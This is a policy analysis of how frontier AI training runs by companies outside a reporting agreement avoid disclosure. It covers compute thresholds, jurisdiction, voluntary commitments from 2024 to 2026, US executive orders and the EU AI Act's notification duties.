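# Large AI Training Runs by Entities in Countries Outside a Reporting Agreement

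## How a training run falls outside a reporting agreement

A training run is the computation in which an AI model learns from data. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. Developers measure the size of a run by counting its FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Since 2023, several governments have required developers to report runs above a certain number of FLOP, called the compute threshold. Researchers have proposed combining these national requirements into a reporting agreement, under which all member countries would require such reports and share some of what they learn.

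A reporting agreement would probably not include every country that has the chips for a large run. A company in a non-member country does not have to report its runs unless a member country finds a way to require it. How hard that is depends on where the company trains, whose chips it uses and what it does with the finished model.

### Measuring a run

The European Commission (2025) gives developers a short formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

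C = N × L × H × U

C is the total computation in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that speed the run uses. U stays well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI development, gives a range of 30 to 50 per cent for large runs.

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. (Other chips convert: in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.) At 40 per cent use:

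100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The biggest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and could do the same work in four days. The biggest training run on Epoch AI's list, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The operation count is only a rough measure. The European Commission accepts an estimate within 30 per cent either way, partly because developers may have to make it before training ends. It also counts every operation equally, whatever the numerical precision. According to the reference table *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an 8-bit run could reach the same threshold in roughly half the time.

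Developers can also estimate training compute, C, from the size of the model and its training data. For many language models, C is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who has chip-hours from the data centre and P and D from the developer can calculate compute both ways and compare the results.

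*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the FLOP threshold as a first filter. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and capability can bring risk, though the relation is only empirical and better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given model needs. National rules have mostly used 10^26 FLOP, or 10^25 in the EU. The international proposals the paper reviews are generally lower, with one at 10^21. The cluster above would pass 10^25 in three days and 10^21 in 25 seconds. In the European Commission's examples, even models with about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, took around 10^23, so a threshold of 10^21 would cover a large part of the industry.

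### What goes into a report, and when

A full report would name the developer and give the run's location, size and purpose, along with the results of safety tests. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, came fairly close to requiring this. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the order broadly required companies to notify the government before a frontier run (one at the leading edge of capability), report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share safety test results. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers also had to state the total compute and whether they had trained on biological sequence data.

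A government could confirm the size and location of a training run, but it would mostly have to rely on what the developer reports about the run's purpose and safety tests. A cloud provider, a company that rents out computing in its data centres, already holds billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that it could probably use these to work out whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the customer has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not learn what data went into the model or whether a particular safety test took place.

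Governments want the report early because they have fewer options once training ends. Chips are physical and scarce, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a process in which the developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the cloud provider checks that notice before granting access to the chips. GovAI (2023), a British research centre, had earlier suggested starting with reports, perhaps voluntary ones, and possibly moving to licences. It wanted a very high threshold so that the rules would not burden other development. The larger aim, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is assurance that nobody carries out a frontier training run without governments' knowledge.

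### The right to make a rule, the power to enforce it, and knowledge of the run

A government that wants a report on a foreign training run can fail to get one for three reasons. It may lack the legal authority to regulate the company, it may have that authority but be unable to enforce its rules where the company is, or it may never learn that the run took place.

International lawyers have long distinguished between making rules and enforcing them. A state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent, but it has much more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad and apply them at home. *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), a survey by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, links the spread of such rules partly to the growing number of multinational corporations. The Permanent Court of International Justice distinguished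 between making and enforcing rules in the *Lotus* case of 1927, after a French and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas and Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted a French officer once his ship had reached Istanbul, and the court found no rule against it. If the ship had sailed straight home to France, Turkey would have had the same law but could not have arrested the officer there without France's consent.

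A state can base such a rule on territory, nationality or effects. Territory covers what a company does inside the country, including the local part of an activity it began abroad. Nationality covers the state's own citizens and companies wherever they act. The effects doctrine covers conduct wholly abroad that has a substantial effect inside the country. The International Law Commission notes that states' reliance on this doctrine in criminal law has been more controversial. The doctrine also fits training badly, because a model has no effect on anyone before it is used.

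These laws can help a government only if it knows about the run. Outsiders can often spot a large data centre, but they cannot easily tell what its owner is computing.

### The four test runs

Four hypothetical training runs illustrate these gaps. In each, the company uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days at 40 per cent utilization, which totals slightly more than 10^26 FLOP.

- Run 1: a non-member's company trains at home and keeps the model there.
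- Run 2: a non-member's company trains at home, then sells access to the model in member countries or publishes its open weights, the trained numerical parameters, for anyone to download.
- Run 3: a non-member's company rents the computing from a member's cloud provider, in a data centre in the member country or in a third country.
- Run 4: a member's company trains through a subsidiary in a non-member country.

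Members have no basis for jurisdiction over Run 1, because the company is foreign, it does nothing on a member's territory, and any effects are still speculative. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, likewise concludes that domestic regulators generally have authority over people and companies inside their territory but not over a foreign provider that does not sell there. Members can only try to influence the company's government or monitor the run from outside.

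If the company in Run 2 sells access to its model in a member country, it is acting on that member's territory, and the member can then require a report as a condition of selling there. However, the report may well come after training has finished. Members have even less leverage over a company that releases its model's weights openly, because it may have no office or revenue in any member country, and taking the file down does not remove copies already downloaded.

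Run 2 has a less obvious gap. Developers often "distil" a large model, which means using it to teach a smaller one. The company could train its large model at home, distil it and sell only the small one abroad. Under the European Commission's counting rules, a developer need not include the compute spent on the large model in the small model's total, although it must include the compute used to generate private training data. A member could therefore have the small model on its market without learning about the large training run.

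In Run 3, the member can require the cloud provider to keep records and to carry out a know-your-customer check, which establishes who a customer is and who owns it before service begins. If the data centre is in a third country, the member can still apply the rule on the basis of the provider's nationality, but the local government may object. Heim and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice overturned two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and they expect similar privacy disputes over reports on foreign cloud customers. The customer can also rent from another provider. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions renting data centres in other jurisdictions as a way to get around checks that depend on where the chips are.

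A member's authority over Run 4 depends on nationality. Its inspectors cannot enter the subsidiary's data centre, but it can order the parent company at home to report what the subsidiary does. Placing the duty on the parent is safer because whether the subsidiary counts as a national depends on both domestic and international rules. Members could also watch for preparations for such a run. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* proposes a registry in which owners of large clusters in member states would report each cluster's location and capacity, and any transfer of part of a cluster to a non-member.

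### Leakage and the burden on members' companies

Leakage is the movement of activity to places where a rule does not apply. Examples include a company that sets up Run 4 to escape reporting and a Run 3 customer who switches to a non-member's cloud provider. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, cloud providers and customers may move to countries with looser rules, leaving the stricter country with less market share and, as a result, less visibility into the activity. Some governments might try to attract this business, as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract companies.

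It is unclear how much training would move to countries outside the agreement, and Heim and colleagues call for research on the question, but hardware costs give a rough idea. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the 700,000-chip data centre at $35 billion, which implies about $5 billion for the cluster in the four test runs. It is hard to believe that a company would relocate $5 billion of buildings and chips to avoid filing a report. But a customer who rents computing power can send the job to another country over the network, so if reporting alone causes leakage, it should appear first among cloud customers.

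Companies in member countries can also complain that they carry a burden their foreign rivals don't. The paperwork is minor, because a developer needs most of the figures anyway to plan the run. Disclosure is the heavier burden. Sastry and colleagues point out that even individual staff moving between a regulator and competing firms could have substantial competitive and security consequences. The complaint is therefore stronger when reports are more detailed, and weak if they give only the developer, place and size of the run. Companies also have an interest in overstating the burden. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, examines how countries and companies use regulation strategically to protect their own position.

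Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues in the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) that sharing reports would help countries enforce their existing rules. He says an international reporting regime would expose companies that split a run between cloud providers and across borders. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among providers in three countries. Each national authority sees only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the authorities would have to add their figures together to see that the run exceeds the threshold. Splitting a run is technically ordinary. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both trained across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

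Heim and colleagues were less worried about splitting a run across providers. They argued that a new generation of models needs about ten times the compute of the last, so an evader would have to find more than ten large providers. That holds for a run far above the threshold, but the test runs barely exceed it and would need only two providers.

Trager's argument requires authorities to collect figures from below the threshold, which means more reports from more companies. It also requires all the countries involved to be members. If one of the three is not, the other two count only 8 × 10^25 FLOP between them, which is too little to be reportable. Trager concedes that customers' confidentiality and national security would limit what countries share, and suggests reporting only metadata where possible. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024)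 compared nine policy areas and found strong benefits in internationalising the oversight of cloud providers, but Trager co-wrote it, so it offers little independent support.

Countries that share information can do so through reciprocity, mutual recognition or both. Under reciprocity, each government passes on information because the other does the same, but this alone still leaves a company filing in both countries. Under mutual recognition, a government accepts a report made to another country's authority in place of its own, so the company files only once. Heim and colleagues combine the two in a proposal for American cloud providers. A provider would report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government, and the United States would accept this, possibly on condition that the ally shared some information in return.

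If a government outside the agreement collects no reports, members have none from it to recognise or exchange. A member that wants to know about that country's training runs has to either impose a reporting duty on the country's companies without their government's consent or give that government a reason to join.

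## The commitments of 2024 to 2026 and who stayed out

As of December 2026 there appears to be no international agreement that obliges anyone to report a training run, so outside governments have none to join. The best-known binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it has no compute threshold. Developers' binding reporting duties come from individual jurisdictions, above all the EU.

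Internationally there are only promises, some of which companies made at a summit in Seoul and through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In September 2026 a group of national leaders called for control of frontier models, and eight days later six American companies signed an accord with President Trump.

### What companies promised at Seoul and to the OECD

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable, how it would test for that risk, and what it would do if a model came close to that level. If no safeguard could keep the risk below that level, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

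This is a serious promise, but it gives a regulator almost no information about any particular run. It contains no FLOP figure and no duty to notify anyone before training. Companies publish a general account and share more sensitive details with trusted parties. The only trusted parties the text names are the companies' home governments or bodies those governments appoint, which doesn't help a member trying to learn about a foreign company's run. A Chinese signatory, for example, could keep the promise by telling Beijing everything and telling Brussels only what is already on its website.

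METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. The 12 included G42, from the United Arab Emirates, but none of the Chinese signatories. The commitments set no penalty for a breach, and the companies that missed the deadline faced no formal consequence.

The OECD's scheme grew out of the G7's Hiroshima Process. In 2023 the G7 drew up what Courthouse News described as an 11-point voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework, a questionnaire in which developers describe how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers online. The first batch, in April 2025, came from twenty organisations.

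Foreign regulators can read these reports, which is an improvement on the Seoul commitments. But the questions cover a company's general practices, so a developer could answer all of them truthfully without mentioning that it had begun a run of 10^26 FLOP the week before. The OECD does not vouch for the answers, and a company can stop reporting whenever it chooses.

### The September call

Finland and Norway led the most recent attempt by governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It appeared on 21 September with signatures from leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), and Uuk reported 22 by early October (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

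The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

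None of these three measures is a duty to report a training run. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, and pre-deployment tests come after training is over. The proposed institution comes closest, but its trigger would be capability. Capability is arguably a better measure of danger than FLOP, but it can't be tested before the model exists, so before training begins governments would have to rely on a forecast or fall back on compute. The call also has no deadline or penalty, so a government could sign it and do nothing without being in breach.

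Neither the United States nor China signed, and their companies train most of the largest models. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India were also absent from the list of 21 September, but Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were on it. The Emirates' signature could be useful, because the country is building very large data centres and the customer in Run 3 might well rent there.

The United States and China, the two big absentees, were both among the 29 signatories of the Bletchley declaration of 2023, according to Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. The United States also signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, a text for governments that accompanied the companies' commitments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Saudi Arabia and the Emirates among the signatories, but not China. In Paris in February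 2025, China signed the closing declaration along with the EU and dozens of others, while the United States and Britain refused, as MIA reported in *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). So China's absence in September does not show that it will never sign a text of this kind, and American policy has changed with the administration. All of these texts were statements of principle, and none required governments to hand over information.

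### What Washington asks of its own companies

The United States examines frontier models under a programme it runs alone. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, one of a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' ability in cyber operations. The agencies use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. They also had to design a voluntary framework for the developers of those models. Under it, companies give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release,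 as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026).

This differs from a report on a training run. The trigger is a model's skill at hacking, so a run of 10^26 FLOP that produced a model mediocre at hacking might not count, and a smaller run might. The test is classified, so other governments could not copy it. The government gets access only at the end, so it might not learn of any of the four test runs until training was over.

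The administration finished the framework in early August and has not published it. Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), reported that the framework sets up cooperation before release and does not restrict open models that are already out. The incentive to take part is the American government's goodwill. One of Axios's sources said China does not care about that, which seems right. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights has no reason to give the American government 30 days of access before release.

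People disagree about how voluntary the framework is for American companies. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a licensing system has emerged anyway. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got clearance for a broad launch in July. The Center is a political opponent of the administration, and some of what it fears, such as favours for one party before an election, is hypothetical. But even a developer who doesn't share those fears could conclude from this sequence of events that refusing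 would be risky.

The most important question for a reporting agreement is whether the framework stops American companies from sharing models with other governments. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, lists this among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and outsiders can't settle it while the text is secret. The indirect evidence is mixed.

*Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the cause of the June export controls as unresolved. Some people trace them to Anthropic's sharing a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, while others blame an older quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If the first account is right, companies have learned to ask permission before they share anything abroad. The controls also applied by nationality,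 so in theory American citizens could still use the models, while foreigners, including some of Anthropic's own staff, could not. An evaluator who works for a foreign regulator would usually be barred too.

The EU, however, did get access. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) put the wait at three months. It appeared on 10 September, about five weeks after the administration finished the framework, so the framework either permits some sharing or allows exceptions. Three months is still a long wait compared with the 30 days that Washington gets before release.

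A rule against sharing models might not apply to a report that gave only a run's developer, location and size, because the report would not contain a model. A company's lawyers may want written confirmation of this before sending a report to Brussels.

### The White House Accord

The companies made their own pledge on 29 September 2026, when leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord is about AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the term Trump prefers.

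*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

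The accord therefore starts at the right moment, during training, and it generates reports, but they go no further than the company's board committee. The accord gives no government, including the American one, a right to see what the committee sees. It also creates no legal obligation. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line in which the signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". At the same event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

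*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines the six companies accepted on 3 December. By the end of that month each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company should also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no date for finishing, and the arrangement is still voluntary. These deadlines seem to be the only progress on any of the commitments since November, and they are purely American. Uuk noted that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said in the autumn that talks on an international agreement were continuing in the G7 and elsewhere.

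The officials who negotiated the dates are building something that looks more like reporting to a government. They lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), one of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will set up a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and similar problems. The task force has told companies that it will not tolerate late notification, although its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The system could also carry notices of training runs if the government asked for them, but as planned it covers only such problems, so a large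 run that goes smoothly would not appear in it.

### Why Washington and Beijing object

The American objection is partly about innovation. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), credits America's lead to its talent and its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The objection is also about who would be in charge. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, and that he wanted sovereign nations to cooperate instead. Trump also doubts the danger itself and has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax".

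American officials could also argue that reciprocity is a bad deal for the United States, which would send out many reports and receive few. American companies carry out a large share of the biggest runs, so most of the reports under an international agreement would be about them.

Virkkunen's answer, as Uuk summarises it, is that good regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. That may be true, but it is hard to test and unlikely to persuade a government that believes it is ahead because it regulates less. The United States already examines its own companies' models before release but has no such arrangement for Chinese ones. A better answer is that an international duty to report would extend some of that scrutiny to those companies' Chinese rivals. Washington would receive few Chinese reports, but they would be the ones it most wanted. A short notice of who is training, where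 and at what size would also burden a company far less than a 30-day wait before launch. These arguments don't answer the objection to international bodies as such, but governments could avoid it by exchanging reports directly, with no central authority, which is close to the cooperation that Kratsios described.

China's position rests on equality between states. At Bletchley its vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, argued that every country has a right to use AI, whatever its size or strength, and that the benefits must reach developing countries. He also wanted AI technologies that people can review, monitor and trace, Courthouse News reported. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and it opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back. On this view,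 a group of rich countries would write rules that suit its own companies, and only the UN lets all other countries take part.

The worry about clubs is reasonable for a reporting agreement. If the members were mostly American allies, a Chinese developer that reported its clusters would be giving their location and capacity to governments that also restrict chip sales to China. Beijing could reasonably ask what else those governments might do with the information.

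The UN route may not create any duty to report. General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states, and the United States and China can each veto binding resolutions in the Security Council. A treaty negotiated at the UN would bind only the countries that ratified it, so others could still stay out. Beijing's appeal to the UN may therefore be sincere and could still postpone reporting for many years. China did not sign the September call, even though its signatories asked UN member states to explore an international institution. It may have disliked the demand for independent evaluators with access to models, or a text that others had drafted. If China wanted to show that it meant what Wu said about monitoring, it could, without anyone else's agreement, start publishing the size and location of its own companies' largest runs.

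### Companies as members in place of their governments

China did not join the ministerial statement at Seoul, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which are among the most capable Chinese developers, did not sign. The Emirati and Saudi governments both joined the ministerial statement. Two Emirati organizations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed the companies' commitments, but no Saudi company did.

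A company's voluntary promise to report its runs can fill gaps in members' laws. Members have no jurisdiction over Run 1, but that matters much less if the company has made such a promise. The same goes for Run 4, because a parent company's promise can cover a subsidiary wherever its data centre is. In Run 2, a promise could bring the report forward to the start of training, before the company has sold anything abroad.

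The existing commitments make no use of this advantage, because companies did not promise to report training runs. A Seoul signatory carrying out any of the four test runs would be committed to publishing a safety framework, but not to telling foreign governments about the run. Under the accord, the board of an American company might hear about Run 1, 2 or 4, but no regulator would. Run 3 is the least covered, because none of these schemes commits a cloud provider to report on a customer. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest providers, did not sign the accord, which would have covered only their own models anyway.

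A Seoul-style commitment could be extended without a treaty to include a notice of each training run's developer, location and size. It is less certain which companies would sign. Those most willing to report are probably the ones that members worry about least, and a company can withdraw just when it has something to hide. Its government can also forbid the report. China could do so by law, and the American export controls of June 2026 applied to a company that had signed at Seoul. Company membership therefore works best where the home government doesn't object to the report but doesn't want to sign anything itself.

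## The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes a reporting duty on any company that puts a large enough model on the European market, whether or not the company's government consents. South Korea has a similar law with a higher threshold and a far smaller fine. Both laws depend on a model reaching the EU or South Korean market, so they can cover Run 2 but do little about a model kept in its home country.

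### Who must notify Brussels, and when

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market, wherever they are established. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. As a rough test, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free. Legally, this is territorial jurisdiction, even if all the company's chips and staff are in another country.

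Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so carries "systemic risk". Its provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. All four test runs use about ten times this threshold amount of compute.

A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute, though its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so this argument should get easier to make for a model of a given size as the biggest models grow. A 10^26 FLOP training run is already only a fifth the size of Grok 4's.

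The reporting duty is in *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second trigger matters more because developers reserve chips long before a big run. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training starts, and to give notice if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations.

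The company would know from its plan that Run 2 would reach 10^26 FLOP, and its two weeks to notify the Commission would begin when it made that estimate. Even without a plan, it would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day of training, and the two weeks would end on about day 17, with 13 days of training left. In either case, the Commission should hear about the run before it ends.

The EU AI Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which a company in the middle of a training run has not yet done. The guidelines address this by referring to companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. But a company could say that it decided to release the model in Europe only after seeing the finished version, and that would be hard to disprove. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice does not seem to have ruled on the point.

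The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at it. The guidelines do not require the location of the chips. The Commission therefore learns the developer and the size of the run automatically, but has to ask for other information. It can request details from the technical documentation, which according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use.

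If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider for not notifying it. The Commission must first find out about the model, which is easy once the model is on sale but hard before then.

### The representative and the penalties

*Article 54* requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before it places a model on the market. The representative is a person or firm established in the Union that answers to the regulator on the provider's behalf. It checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market, and provides information when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, makes a reasoned request. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the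 rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

That last duty is more effective than it looks. A foreign company can ignore EU regulators, but a European firm that represents several developers would risk its reputation and licence if it failed to comply. However, the company needs no representative until it brings the model to market, so the AI Office may have nobody in the Union to ask during training.

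The Commission's powers come in steps. Article 91 lets it request documents and other information, but it must set a deadline and state the fines for false or incomplete answers. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with outside experts if it chooses, and lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. All three articles are directed at providers, and none gives the Commission a technical means of cutting off a foreign server.

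WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore in theory owe up to 30 per cent of it, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

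### Run 2 with paid access

Suppose the company behind Run 2 plans to sell subscriptions in France and Germany. It estimates that the run will use more than 10^25 FLOP and notifies the Commission around the start of training. During training, it prepares its documentation and safety tests. Before launch, it appoints a representative, perhaps in Dublin, and publishes a summary of its training data. The Commission then knows who trained the model, how large the run was, and whom to ask for more information.

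If the company skips all of this and opens its website to European customers, the Commission will notice the model, because the company has to advertise it to find customers. Outsiders such as Epoch AI can often estimate its training compute. The Commission can then classify the model, demand the missing figures and impose a fine. The authorities can seize any assets the company has in Europe, such as subsidiaries, bank accounts or payments owed by European customers. A company without such assets would still lose business, since few European banks or manufacturers would want to depend on a product that the Commission was trying to withdraw.

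The report might still come late if the company launches at home first and says that it had no European plans during training.

### Run 2 with open weights

If the company instead publishes the weights on a download site, its formal obligations stay almost the same. The European Commission counts the first upload to a public repository as placing the model on the market, and the developer is the provider even though someone else hosts the file. The Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, including appointing a representative, but these exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk, so none of them apply to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

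In practice the Commission has far less power, because the company may have no presence in Europe. If the company doesn't appoint a representative, the remedy is a fine, and one country's courts do not usually collect another's fines. In a similar case under privacy law, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. A recall would be even less effective, since it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

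European companies that use the weights do not take over the developer's duties either. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Run 2 that would be about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or ten days on the whole cluster. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A German company could therefore build a popular product on the model without taking on any obligations for the original training run, even though the developer required to report that run is out of the EU's reach.

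The EU can enforce its rules more easily against some publishers of open weights than others. Alibaba, for example, is a large group that sells cloud services in Europe. Enforcement would be harder against a small laboratory with no business outside China, though it could owe the same notice.

### When the developer has excluded the EU

Some developers already try to avoid the EU AI Act by declaring that their model is not for Europe. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, a model it released in 2024, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

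The European Commission's guidelines cover this case. Suppose the developer in Run 2 supplies its model only to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a translation tool and sells the tool in Germany. The model then counts as having reached the EU market. If the developer said nothing about Europe, it is the provider and must submit the notice, even though it had no dealings with anyone in Europe. If it excluded both distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Singapore company becomes the provider instead.

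That company would then have to report a training run it did not carry out, and it may not know how much compute the run used. The guidelines do not explain where it would get the figure. It could ask the developer, but the developer has no duty to answer.

A licence that only partly excludes the EU probably won't protect a developer from the AI Act. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the EU. But it lets Europeans use products that contain those models, so it is hard to call the licence a clear exclusion of use in the EU.

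Under the rule, a developer outside the EU that releases open weights without excluding Europe is the only provider, and the Commission may be unable to make it comply. If the developer does exclude Europe and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company is the provider. The exclusion therefore gives the Commission a provider it can easily hold responsible, though one that knows less about the model than the developer does.

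### Why the other runs escape

The EU AI Act does not cover Run 1 because its model never reaches the Union market, so the company is not a provider. This is true regardless of the run's size or the model's capabilities.

However, the guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if its owner uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A company that kept its model on its own servers at home but used it to decide on loan applications from Spain would probably be a provider, while one that used its model only for its own research would not.

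The AI Act's reporting duties do not depend on where the chips are, so they fit Run 3 poorly. A foreign company could rent a data centre in Finland, train a model there and take the weights home. If nobody supplied the model in the EU, neither the customer nor the cloud provider would have to report anything under these provisions. The developer's nationality does not matter either. A French company that trained a model through a subsidiary abroad, as in Run 4, and sold it only outside the EU would not have to give notice. The EU could pass rules for both cases, but it chose to regulate models supplied in its market.

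### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year it held discussions that its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. It still prefers to start with these, but since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to compel providers to answer.

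The AI Office used the power within weeks, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, represents foreign providers in the EU, so he has seen the process first-hand but also has a commercial interest in it.

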